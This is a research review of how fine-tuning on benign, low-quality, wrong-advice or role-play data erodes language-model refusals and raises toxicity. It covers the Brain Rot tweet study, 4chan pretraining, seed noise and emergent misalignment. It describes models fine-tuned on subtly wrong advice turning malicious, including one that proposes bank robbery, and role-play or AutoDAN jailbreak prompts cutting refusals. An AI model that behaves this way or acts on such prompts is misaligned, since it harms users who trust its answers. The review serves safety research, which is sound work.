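Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, criticise earlier work for under-specified or limited settings. They point to SaLoRA and SafeLoRA, two well-known methods for preserving safety during fine-tuning, whose experiments differed in the layers trained, LoRA rank, learning rate, number of epochs, harmful questions and judge. These differences make the results very hard to compare.

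Their own experiment covered four aligned models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. They trained each on Alpaca and on four datasets with checkable answers: school maths (GSM8k), science questions with reasoning (Science10k), multiple-choice science (ARC) and yes/no reading questions (BoolQ). For each pairing of model and dataset, they tried LoRA ranks of 16 and 64, applied LoRA either to two kinds of attention matrix or to all linear layers, and tested the model after each of five epochs. Llama Guard 3 judged the models' answers to 1,840 unsafe prompts.

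They kept the learning rate at 0.0002 throughout, so the experiment can't show how much that setting matters. Nor can it separate rank from layers, because the paper averages the four combinations and reports only their overall spread. For each model and dataset, the table gives the percentage of harmful answers at the most accurate checkpoint:

| Model | Before | GSM8k | Science10k | ARC | BoolQ |
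|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

Measurement error mostly explains why ARC looks by far the most dangerous dataset for the Qwen models. Its answers are single letters, and models trained on it began to answer harmful requests with single letters too. Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. A toxicity classifier would probably make the opposite mistake and rate a model that only outputs "C" as completely non-toxic. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always checking that the output is coherent before interpreting a safety score.

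The number of epochs affects harmfulness, but studies disagree on the direction. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell. Qi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate when fine-tuned on Alpaca fell from 31.8% after one epoch to 23.0% after five. Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness held steady or kept rising over five epochs. Two datasets that produce different harmfulness rates after one epoch may therefore produce similar rates after five, or their ranking may reverse.

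The choice of test can even determine whether a model appears more or less harmful after fine-tuning. After training on GSM8k, Llama-3.1-8B was less harmful than the original model on SORRY-Bench prompts but more harmful on BeaverTails-Intent prompts. For Llama-3.2-1B, harmfulness often fell over the five epochs while compliance rose.

### Changing the method and keeping the data

Taraghi and colleagues compared LoRA with three other methods that train a small number of parameters. IA³ learns vectors that scale some of the model's internal values up or down. Prompt-Tuning leaves the model unchanged and learns "virtual tokens" to put in front of every input, and P-Tuning is a more elaborate version of Prompt-Tuning. They applied all four methods to the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models introduced earlier, mostly on two conversational datasets, UltraChat and UltraFeedback, with about 20,800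 examples from each. They trained every configuration three times.

The cleanest comparison uses UltraFeedback with the same learning rate and five epochs throughout. The figures below are changes from the original models, averaged over all four. Safety is in percentage points, and the other columns use either the 0-to-1 accuracy scale or the BBQ bias scale.

| Method | Safety | Ambiguous accuracy | Ambiguous bias | Disambiguated bias |
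|---|---|---|---|---|
| IA³ | +1.0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | +4.9 | −0.059 | +0.007 | 0.000 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | +7.1 | −0.060 | −0.018 | +0.026 |
| Prompt-Tuning, 20 tokens | −6.3 | −0.094 | −0.040 | −0.001 |
| Prompt-Tuning, 100 tokens | −13.2 | −0.328 | −0.061 | +0.003 |
| P-Tuning, 20 tokens | −15.3 | −0.216 | −0.002 | +0.021 |
| P-Tuning, 50 tokens | +2.3 | −0.240 | −0.027 | +0.031 |

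With the same training data, accuracy on ambiguous questions stayed level under IA³ but fell by about 33 percentage points under Prompt-Tuning with 100 tokens. P-Tuning lowered safety by 15 points with 20 virtual tokens but raised it slightly with 50. Taraghi and colleagues found no significant difference between any two LoRA ranks or prompt lengths, but each comparison covered only four models, so a paired Wilcoxon test could not have given a p-value below 0.125.

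The bias scores moved much less, partly because two changes offset each other. Prompt-Tuning with 100 tokens made the models abstain far less often, but the ambiguous bias score still fell, so their guesses must have leaned less towards the stereotype. On the four-model averages, that lean fell very roughly from 0.34 to 0.10, as it would if the models were answering almost at random.

IA³ may also seem safer than it is. It trains so few parameters that, at the same learning rate as the other methods, it may hardly have changed the models.

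Taraghi and colleagues found no significant overall difference in safety or fairness between UltraChat and UltraFeedback, and very little difference between conversational data and a coding dataset. The method and the starting model mattered more. But UltraChat and UltraFeedback are both filtered collections of polished, machine-written answers, so the lack of a significant difference between them doesn't rule out an effect from tweets or spam.

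Taraghi and colleagues also conclude that learning rate had no consistent effect on safety, though the lower rate preserved more accuracy on ambiguous questions. This appears to conflict with the doubling on Alpaca. One reason may be that Qi and colleagues retrained all of Llama-2's weights. Another may be that Taraghi and colleagues dropped ten models that produced invalid output, most of them trained at the higher rate, and another 19 that could barely hold a conversation.

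### Variation between identical runs

A random seed is a number that fixes the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples and the starting values in LoRA's matrix A. Two runs that differ only in their seed should give the same result if the measurement is reliable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of reasoning rather than safety, calls the spread between such runs the "noise floor", because it appears even when researchers have changed nothing of interest. In that study, variation from training was about twice as large as the sampling error that papers usually report.

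Fraser and colleagues measured this spread for safety. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on Alpaca, five times each with different seeds, and recorded the share of 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench that each model fulfilled. Fine-tuning raised that share substantially in every case, so noise can't explain the increase, but the size of the increase varied between seeds. In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

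They also questioned the same trained model five times at a temperature of 0.7. (Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at zero it always takes the most probable one.) The answers varied enough to affect a researcher's conclusions, and generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased average harmfulness for Llama but made no visible difference for Mistral. Even for Llama, results across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one trained model could have reached the opposite conclusion.

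Fairness can vary more between training runs than general ability does. In *Your fairness may vary* (2021), changing only the seed of a toxic-text classifier left its accuracy between 0.79 and 0.80, while a measure of unequal treatment across religions ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that the cognitive biases of language models trained on the same instructions varied moderately, but that the patterns were stable when averaged over three seeds. But *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026), which tracked social bias in a model's internal activations, reports a standard deviation of only 0.003 across three seeds, though bias in the model's written output may vary more.

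### How large a difference has to be

Suppose a researcher trains Llama once on each of two datasets and finds that the second model fulfils 6 points more of the unsafe requests. The range from 73% to 82% gives a rough test of whether this means anything. For five draws from a normal distribution, the expected range is 2.33 standard deviations, so the standard deviation between seeds is

$$\sigma \approx \frac{0.82 - 0.73}{2.33} \approx 0.039$$

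The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2σ. To exceed what seeds alone would produce 95% of the time, it must be larger than

$$d_{\min} = 1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 2.77\,\sigma \approx 0.11$$

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) uses the same 2.77σ rule for speech models. Under this rule, a gap of 6 points is well within the noise, and the researcher would need a gap of about 11. If the models that Qi and colleagues trained had the same spread, the differences they found between Alpaca and Dolly (4 points for Llama-2 and 8 for GPT-3.5 Turbo) would both be below that threshold.

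Training each dataset with *n* seeds and comparing the averages divides the threshold by √*n*. Five seeds bring it down to about 5 points, or nearer 6 after a correction for the small sample. But a true difference that only just equals the threshold will pass the test about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, the number of runs per dataset is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

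For a difference of 5 points, that means about ten runs on each dataset.

These thresholds are approximate. Fraser and colleagues singled out the 73–82% range as their most extreme, so a typical spread is smaller. With only five runs, the true σ could also plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, which puts the single-run threshold between about 6 and 31 points.

The figure also doesn't carry over to toxicity or bias. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* estimates, only to within an order of magnitude, that detecting a difference of the same nominal size would take between 1 and 94 runs, depending on the fairness measure and the group attribute. Neither Hawkins and colleagues' single runs nor Fraser and colleagues' repeated questioning of one trained model shows how much toxicity scores vary across seeds.

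### Controls for a study of a data property

A researcher who wants to credit a change in toxicity or bias to one property of the data needs at least these controls:

- The same number of answer tokens and training steps for each dataset. Equal numbers of examples aren't enough. Fraser and colleagues used 14,624 examples from both Dolly and Alpaca, but OpenAI charged them $37.95 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on Dolly and $17.42 on Alpaca, because Dolly contains more tokens. The datasets in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiment differ far more, with about 2,200 characters of answers per epoch in ARC and 8.6 million in Alpaca. (The paper labels these lengths as tokens, but an average of 4.38 for answers that are all "True" or "False" must be a count of letters.)
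- The same method, rank, layers, learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. One shared recipe may still suit one dataset better, so the researcher should repeat the comparison at a second learning rate and check that the datasets keep their order.
- Several seeds per dataset, with every result reported. Five is a reasonable start, and the spread among them gives the threshold for that particular measure.
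- The same prompts, temperature and judge for every model, including the original, and a check that the answers are coherent.
- Comparable final loss. Loss is the average of −log *p* over the answer tokens, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. If it has fallen much further on one dataset, the model has learned more from that dataset, and the extra learning could account for the damage.

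If the datasets are matched on loss, the measure should be the fall in loss on examples held back from training, not the raw loss. Tweets are harder to predict than textbook answers, so a model would have to memorise the tweets to reach the same raw loss. One dataset may need more tokens than another to produce the same fall, so the researcher can't always match both tokens and the fall in loss. Matching the fall could also hide a real effect if low-quality text causes harm by forcing larger changes to the model. The researcher should therefore compare the datasets once at equal tokens and once at an equal fall in loss. If a difference appears only at equal tokens, it may be explained by how much the model learned from each dataset.

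## Social-media text and low-quality data

Low-quality text can be short and trivial, sensational, factually wrong or offensive, and these faults have different effects. Training on short tweets made some models much more likely to answer harmful requests. Deliberately wrong advice made models give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, while ordinary human mistakes had little clear effect. Toxic forum posts made a model easier to detoxify, but it was trained on them before alignment. Of the main experiments, only the one on forum posts measured toxicity, and none tested for stereotypes.

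### The Brain Rot study

"Brain rot" is a popular name for the harm that trivial online content supposedly does to people's minds. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether such content also harms language models. They continued pre-training four instruction-tuned models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 4B, and Qwen2.5 7B and 0.5B) on 1.22 million tokens of posts from Twitter (now X) for three epochs, updating all the weights. They then trained each model on 5,000 Alpaca examples so that it would follow instructions properly again.

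Xing and colleagues drew the posts from a collection of a million and defined junk in two ways:

- M1 measures engagement. Junk tweets have fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. Control tweets have more than 100 tokens and no engagement at all.
- M2 measures content. GPT-4o-mini classified tweets as junk if they contained things like conspiracy theories, clickbait, spam or boasts about exotic holidays, and as high quality if they were accurate, thoughtful or educational. Its labels matched those of human annotators 76% of the time.

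Harmful compliance was measured with two sets of prompts: AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions, and HH-RLHF prompts, written by human testers trying to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o graded the responses to produce a risk score out of 100, where higher means more harmful. A third test, TRAIT, describes everyday situations and asks the model to choose what to do. Its psychopathy score, also out of 100, depends on how often the model picks the callous option.

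These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Text used for continual pre-training | AdvBench risk | HH-RLHF risk | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 57.2 | 2.2 |
| Long, unpopular tweets (M1 control) | 68.0 | 63.4 | 39.7 |
| Short, popular tweets (M1 junk) | 88.8 | 70.8 | 75.7 |
| Tweets judged high quality (M2 control) | 83.8 | 61.8 | 25.8 |
| Tweets judged junk (M2 junk) | 84.4 | 70.2 | 46.1 |
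| Random tweets | 83.1 | 67.8 | – |
| Cleaned web pages (C4) | 75.2 | 62.8 | – |

Xing and colleagues gave the model with no extra pre-training the same Alpaca training as the others, so it is not quite the original Llama. This makes the comparison fair but hides any damage from Alpaca, which Qi and colleagues found to raise harmful compliance by itself. The score of 61.4 may therefore already include a substantial loss of safety, and the full rebound is unknown without a score for the original model.

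### Separating tweets from junk

The control tweets help separate how much of each rise came from training on any tweets and how much came from junk. Under M1, the control tweets raised AdvBench risk by 6.6 points, and junk raised it by another 20.8. Under M2, the high-quality control tweets raised it by 22.4 points, and junk added only 0.6, so content quality made almost no difference on AdvBench. However, no mixture of tweets pushed the score above 90.6, so the model trained on high-quality tweets, already at 83.8, may have had little room to get worse.

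HH-RLHF risk followed a different pattern. The control tweets raised it by 6.2 points under M1 and 4.6 under M2, and junk added 7.4 and 8.4. Judged quality seems to matter here, but differences of this size could be due to chance. Fraser and colleagues' results suggested that two single runs may need to differ by as much as 11 points on a compliance test before chance is an unlikely explanation. The tables for Llama give one figure per mixture, with no spread across seeds.

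The C4 result shows that much of the apparent social-media effect is not specific to social media. Random tweets raised AdvBench risk by 21.7 points, and the same amount of cleaned web text from C4 raised it by 13.8. The long, unpopular tweets did less damage than the web text, so ranking datasets by their similarity to social media would put those two in the wrong order.

Mixing junk and control tweets in different proportions tests whether more junk does more harm. With M1, AdvBench risk was 68.0 with no junk, 68.6 with 20%, 89.0 with 50%, 90.6 with 80% and 88.8 with junk alone. Risk rose mainly between 20% and 50% junk, then levelled off. With M2, risk was higher in the mixtures, at 89.6 with 50% junk and 89.8 with 80%, than with junk alone, which suggests that judged quality was not the cause.

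### The effect of length

M1 combines shortness with popularity, so Xing and colleagues also selected tweets on each property alone. Llama's AdvBench risk was 89.8 after training on short tweets and 61.2 after training on long ones, which is practically the same as with no tweets. Popularity alone made a much smaller difference, with a risk of 71.2 for popular tweets and 64.8 for tweets with no engagement. Length therefore accounts for most of the rise under M1.

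Tweet length may also explain why both M2 datasets did so much damage. About half the tweets in the collection have 30 tokens or fewer, and only 1.3% have more than 100. A set chosen for its content will therefore consist mostly of fairly short tweets, whether GPT-4o-mini classified them as high-quality or junk. The scores for the high-quality, junk and random sets are all within 1.3 points of each other, as we would expect if length were responsible.

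But datasets with the same number of tokens can take different numbers of training steps. A dataset of 1.22 million tokens holds more than 40,000 tweets if each is under 30 tokens, but fewer than 12,200 if each is over 100. Xing and colleagues used batches of eight, so the model trained on short tweets took more than three times as many steps, unless the training software joined tweets into longer sequences. Qi and colleagues' results with different batch sizes suggest that extra steps could themselves raise harmful compliance.

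The length result is also evidence against the idea that poor text weakens safety by damaging the model generally, because the data that most harmed reasoning was not the data that most harmed safety. On difficult school science questions, junk chosen for popularity lowered accuracy by 16.6 points relative to its control, and junk chosen for shortness lowered it by 10.0. On AdvBench, junk chosen for popularity raised risk by 6.4 points, and junk chosen for shortness raised it by 28.6.

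Xing and colleagues attribute the loss of reasoning to "thought-skipping". Models trained on junk often answered without working through the problem, perhaps because training on the posts had made their answers brief. Such a model might also answer without the caution that leads to a refusal, but this is conjecture.

### Results for the other models

The AdvBench results for the three Qwen models are less dramatic:

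| Model | No tweets | M1 control | M1 junk | M2 control | M2 junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.8 | 43.2 | 44.4 | 30.8 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 67.0 | 71.2 | 88.0 | 74.4 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.2 | 39.0 | 46.4 | 33.8 | 26.2 |

M1 junk (short, popular tweets) was worse than its control in all four models, by 11.6 points on average, although the gap for Qwen2.5 7B was only 1.2. M2 junk (superficial or sensational content) was worse by an average of 1 point, and in Qwen3 it was better than the control. On HH-RLHF risk, M1 junk also scored 3 to 11 points above its control in every model. The evidence that M1 junk increases harmful compliance is therefore fairly consistent, but the evidence that M2 junk does so is weak.

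The psychopathy result is largely specific to Llama. About half of Llama's rise came from training on tweets of any kind, since even the long, unpopular ones raised the score from 2.2 to 39.7. The score also moved erratically under M2, where high-quality tweets alone gave 25.8, a mixture with 80% junk gave 9.3, and pure junk gave 46.1. In Qwen2.5 7B, psychopathy never exceeded 2.6. Qwen3 started at 21.5 and fell to about 2 or less in nearly every case. A property of the data with a strong, general effect on character would not produce such different results.

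None of these tests measures toxicity or stereotyping, and a model can choose the callous option in a questionnaire without insulting anyone. The study is at best indirect evidence that toxic language returns, and it provides no evidence about bias. An automatic classifier scored the junk tweets as slightly more toxic than the controls, which would complicate any future toxicity test on the same data.

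The claim that the damage persists is also uncertain for safety. Xing and colleagues tried to repair Llama with up to 50,000 Alpaca examples, but its AdvBench risk remained 17.4 points above the comparison model's. Alpaca is a poor remedy for lost refusals, however, because fine-tuning on it can itself cause a model to lose them. Guo and colleagues found that a few safety examples can restore refusal, but Xing and colleagues did not try any.

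### Toxic forum posts before alignment

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that training on more toxic text during pre-training made models less toxic, provided that the models were detoxified afterwards. They trained a series of Olmo-1B models, which have one billion parameters, from scratch. Every model received the same amount of C4, to which they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content, until these made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They trained two models on each mixture, using different seeds.

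They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity, including supervised fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data, DPO, and steering, which changes the model's activations as it generates text without changing its weights. The scores below come from Perspective API and run from 0 to 100.

| Treatment after pre-training | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
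|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained without it. After any of the treatments in the table, it was less toxic. The difference was small for supervised fine-tuning and large for DPO. Strong steering worked best but made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Steered models also became more toxic again once 4chan exceeded about 10% of the data.

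Li and colleagues explain this by the way in which models store concepts. A model represents many more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features must overlap. They define the entanglement of feature *i* as its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here each *v* is a direction of length 1 in the space of activations. With *N* features in *M* dimensions, the largest overlap cannot be smaller than

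$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

The idea was tested in a tiny model with 12 features and 4 dimensions, where this limit is 0.43. When one group of features was rare in the training data, those features were more entangled than the rest. As their share of the data grew, their entanglement fell towards the average.

Applied to toxicity, the argument is that a model trained on almost no toxic text has no separate direction for toxicity in its activations. Steering activations away from toxicity then also moves them away from unrelated concepts that share its direction, so strong steering damages the model. A model trained on plenty of toxic text can represent toxicity separately, so steering affects little else. As evidence, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activations of each attention head. These classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate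 on average in the model with 25% 4chan data, and more of them were very accurate. This matters because steering acts on the 30 heads with the most accurate classifiers.

This result depends on the order of training. The 4chan posts came first and gave the model a clearer concept of toxicity, which the later treatment used to suppress toxic output. When someone fine-tunes an aligned model on forum posts, the toxic text comes last and no such treatment follows. The untreated models in the table are a better guide to that case, and they became more toxic with 4chan data. Gehman and colleagues saw the same in GPT-2 when toxic web documents came at the end of its training.

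The effect of ordinary instruction data also depends on whether the model is already aligned. Supervised fine-tuning lowered toxicity in Li and colleagues' base models, while fine-tuning on Dolly raised it in most of the aligned models that Hawkins and colleagues tested. Alignment has already removed much of a model's toxicity, so further fine-tuning has less left to reduce than it would in a base model.

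Li and colleagues' 4chan model might even be more vulnerable to rebound than their clean model. On RealToxicityPrompts, DPO reduced the 4chan model's toxicity score by 33 points, compared with 1.5 points for the clean model. If later fine-tuning on harmless data completely undid the effect of DPO, the 4chan model would return to 46 and the clean model to 31. Li and colleagues did not fine-tune the detoxified models again, so nobody knows how much of the improvement would survive.

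No published experiment seems to have trained an aligned model on ordinary Reddit, forum or 4chan posts and then measured its toxicity against a suitable control. The Brain Rot results cannot substitute for one, because Xing and colleagues limit their conclusions to Twitter and point out that Reddit has longer arguments and threaded discussions. If short posts were the main problem on Twitter, Reddit text might do less damage to refusals. It could still teach a model to be abusive, since that depends on the content of posts and not only on their length.

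### Low quality as wrong answers

Fine-tuning on wrong answers can do much more damage than fine-tuning on trivial tweets. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o behaved maliciously on unrelated subjects after fine-tuning on code with hidden security flaws, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the finding from code to incorrect advice.

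Researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They also had it write a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. The obviously wrong answers were often absurd, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail and were harder to spot.

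Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set and gave it 44 unrelated prompts. A grader checked the responses for malicious intent to harm or control people, or for encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. Models trained on wrong answers in any field became misaligned, while those trained on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice, so removing only the obvious errors could leave the more harmful ones.

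Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the experiment with four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They trained the models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, which the data's creators had filtered to remove anything overtly harmful. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to eight open-ended questions were then misaligned. When the models were trained on good advice in the same fields instead, at most 0.42% of their answers were misaligned. The two versions of the data share a subject and a format, so this difference is strong evidence that the harmful advice caused the misalignment.

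### The share of wrong data needed

Wang and colleagues varied the share of incorrect examples in fine-tuning sets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, whereas insecure code had to make up 75% of the examples. They warn that these are not lower limits, because other research on poisoned data has changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that became more active after training on wrong answers. The one with the strongest influence on misalignment was most active on text quoting morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The feature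 became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data (300 examples) was wrong, even though the models still scored 0% for misalignment.

These features suggest why a model fine-tuned on bad car advice may also recommend robbing a bank. During pre-training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious and sarcastic ones. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the character who gives bad advice, because imitating that character makes those answers more probable. The model then also shows the character's other behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this account with persona directions extracted before any misaligned model existed.

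This mechanism differs from forgetting. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the standard version. If the misalignment came from losing safety training, a model without that training should have been affected much less. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. In a GPT-4o model made misaligned by training on insecure code, fewer than 200 examples of secure code removed almost all of it, and correct health advice worked nearly as well.

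### Human mistakes and human web text

All this wrong advice came from language models instructed to give it. Most developers are more likely to have data with honest mistakes, so Wang and colleagues tested real human errors: insecure functions from public code, poor answers to maths questions, and general questions and answers that were broken or violated content rules. They compared these with better examples of the same kinds.

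Here misalignment rose only when incoherence did. Both could appear after 5 to 10 training steps, but once Wang and colleagues excluded models that were too incoherent, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset. Flawed data were only slightly and inconsistently worse than good data, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. Wang and colleagues think the models produced garbled answers, a few of which happened to look malicious.

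The unfamiliar style of human writing seems to cause more of the harm than the mistakes do. Training on the answers caused less incoherence and misalignment after GPT-4o made light, often barely noticeable changes to them. Shimabucoro et al. and Fraser et al. likewise found that training a model on its own answers harms it less than training it on answers from another source.

Vetter and colleagues also looked for human text that should have been especially harmful. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the persona features, and found texts including descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercion and abuse, and sarcastic or political blog posts. They paired 1,000 of these documents with suitable prompts, removed web clutter and fine-tuned three models on them. For comparison, they had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers based on the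 same documents.

The human documents produced misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time and often made the models incoherent. In the worst case, 83% of Llama's answers made no sense. The machine-written versions produced misalignment in up to 10.8% of answers, with only 5% incoherent. The choice of human documents made little difference, as random web pages had much the same effect as the selected ones. The choice of documents mattered more for the machine-written pairs. At the highest learning rate, pairs based on the selected documents made 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random documents. Vetter and colleagues conclude that harmful themes contribute but are not enough, and that the question-and-answer format or the phrasing of machine-written text also plays an important part.

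Their scoring makes the contrast between human and machine-written text look sharper than it is, however. An incoherent answer can't count as misaligned, so a model that mostly produces nonsense will have a low misalignment rate whatever its character. Dividing by the coherent answers alone gives a different picture at the highest learning rate:

| Model | Human documents | Machine-written pairs |
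|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.6% | 7.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.7% | 11.5% |

The difference disappears for Gemma 2 and narrows for Gemma 3. These percentages are based on small samples, since each evaluation used only 240 answers and most of Gemma 2's were incoherent after training on human documents. At the lowest learning rate, where the models stayed more coherent, both kinds of data caused little misalignment. The experiment therefore shows that training on villainous web text is a poor way to produce a fluent, malicious model, but it is weaker evidence that such text leaves a model's character unchanged.

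### Whether wrong advice is benign, and what it does to toxicity

Data with wrong advice are only partly benign. They contain no insults or openly harmful requests, so a filter for toxic language would let them through, and a developer could use them in good faith. But bad medical advice can hurt someone who follows it, and in the experiments that produced strong effects, the wrong answers were deliberate. The human errors are closer to what benign fine-tuning usually means, and they produced almost no effect.

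The main results of both studies also leave out standard tests of toxicity and social bias. Their definition of misalignment, which covers malice and crime, only partly overlaps with toxicity and bias. It includes a calm recommendation to commit fraud, which isn't toxic, and would probably exclude a casual stereotype about women drivers.

There are two hints that the outcomes overlap. Before any further training, 7% of the helpful-only GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, and many of these were unprompted lists of insults or reckless instructions. Fine-tuning on some harmless human datasets raised the rate up to threefold, mostly by producing more of the same types of misaligned answers. That resembles a rise in toxicity after benign fine-tuning, but the model had never had safety training, and Wang and colleagues don't know whether other models behave the same way.

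Vetter and colleagues' work on Gemma 2 offers a hint about bias. The feature that was most effective at producing misalignment made the model prescribe moral rules for how men and women should behave, and strengthening it led to misaligned answers 35% of the time. Sexism can apparently be part of a broader pattern of misaligned behavior. But Vetter and colleagues strengthened that feature directly and did not test whether fine-tuning on wrong advice makes a model's answers more sexist.

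## Role-play and conversational data

Training a model to speak as a fictional character can make it answer many more harmful requests, especially if the character is a villain. Naming a role in the prompt while leaving the answers unchanged has a smaller effect, which varies by model. The main experiments on role-play measured compliance with harmful requests but not toxicity or social bias. There seems to be no controlled test of conversational form.

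### Training on one character at a time

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately on each of 95 characters from RoleBench, a collection of role-play questions and answers. The average role-play score rose from 19.62 to 27.32, while the share of harmful AdvBench requests that the models refused fell from 98.46% to 74.78%. The role-play score measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer. Half of the score comes from general instructions with plain reference answers, so it is a poor measure of how fully a model has adopted a character's voice.

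They then trained three models on ten characters and averaged the refusal rates over three sets of harmful requests:

| Model | Before | After training all weights | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 83.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 85.7% |

Refusals fell in every case, but refusal rates differed widely between characters. A model trained to play Freddy Krueger, the child killer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused only 23.5% of harmful requests, and one trained to play Gaston, the vain hunter in Disney's *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. Models trained to play Stephen Hawking and Queen Catherine, whom Zhao and colleagues classed as positive characters, refused 88.9% and 94.0%.

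This contrast suggests that fine-tuning by itself caused little of the damage, since the models that played benign characters were fine-tuned too. But the villains' data differ in subject as well as voice, because RoleBench includes questions about each character's life, and much of Krueger's involves murder. Fine-tuning on the same questions with answers in a neutral voice would have helped separate the effect of subject from that of voice.

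Research on personas assigned by prompt rather than by training is consistent with these results. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) cites early work in which negative personas made models much more toxic and positive ones gave only limited protection. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that models play characters less faithfully as the characters become less moral, so alignment seems to make villainous roles harder for them to play. Fine-tuning on a villain's answers may weaken this effect. Fine-tuning might also make models safer, and *Beyond Refusal Patterns* proposes training a deliberately safe role into a model as a defence against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its safety training).

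### What the refusal rate leaves out

Zhao and colleagues did not measure toxicity or bias. GPT-4o judged only whether an answer explicitly rejected the request, which can be misleading even as a measure of harm. One test question asks what would happen if the user gave their mother bleach to drink. The original model warned that it could kill her, which is a good answer. The model trained as Gaston joked that "no one drinks like Gaston", which is callous but gives no instructions. Neither answer is a refusal, so they score the same, and a toxicity classifier might find little abuse in either.

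A model can also appear safer because it has lost an ability. After role-play training of all its weights, Gemma's refusal rate for requests disguised with a cipher rose from 25% to 77.5%. Zhao and colleagues think the training had weakened the models' ability to decode such requests. By contrast, Llama's refusal rate for requests disguised by AutoDAN, which automatically writes fluent jailbreak prompts, fell from 100% to 29.9%.

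### The conflict between role and safety

Zhao and colleagues argue that a model immersed in a role can use the character's manner to justify a harmful answer. For example, the playful tone of Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, carried over into harmful answers. If they are right, the dangerous examples should differ by character, so a general filter for harmful data will miss some of them.

Their method, SaRFT, looks for those examples by giving the original model two different system prompts. One describes the character. The other adds instructions to be disrespectful and dishonest and to ignore moral and legal limits. For each training question *x* and answer *y*, they calculate

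$$R = \log p_{\text{char}}(y\mid x) - \log p_0(y\mid x), \qquad U = \log p_{\text{bad}}(y\mid x) - \log p_0(y\mid x)$$

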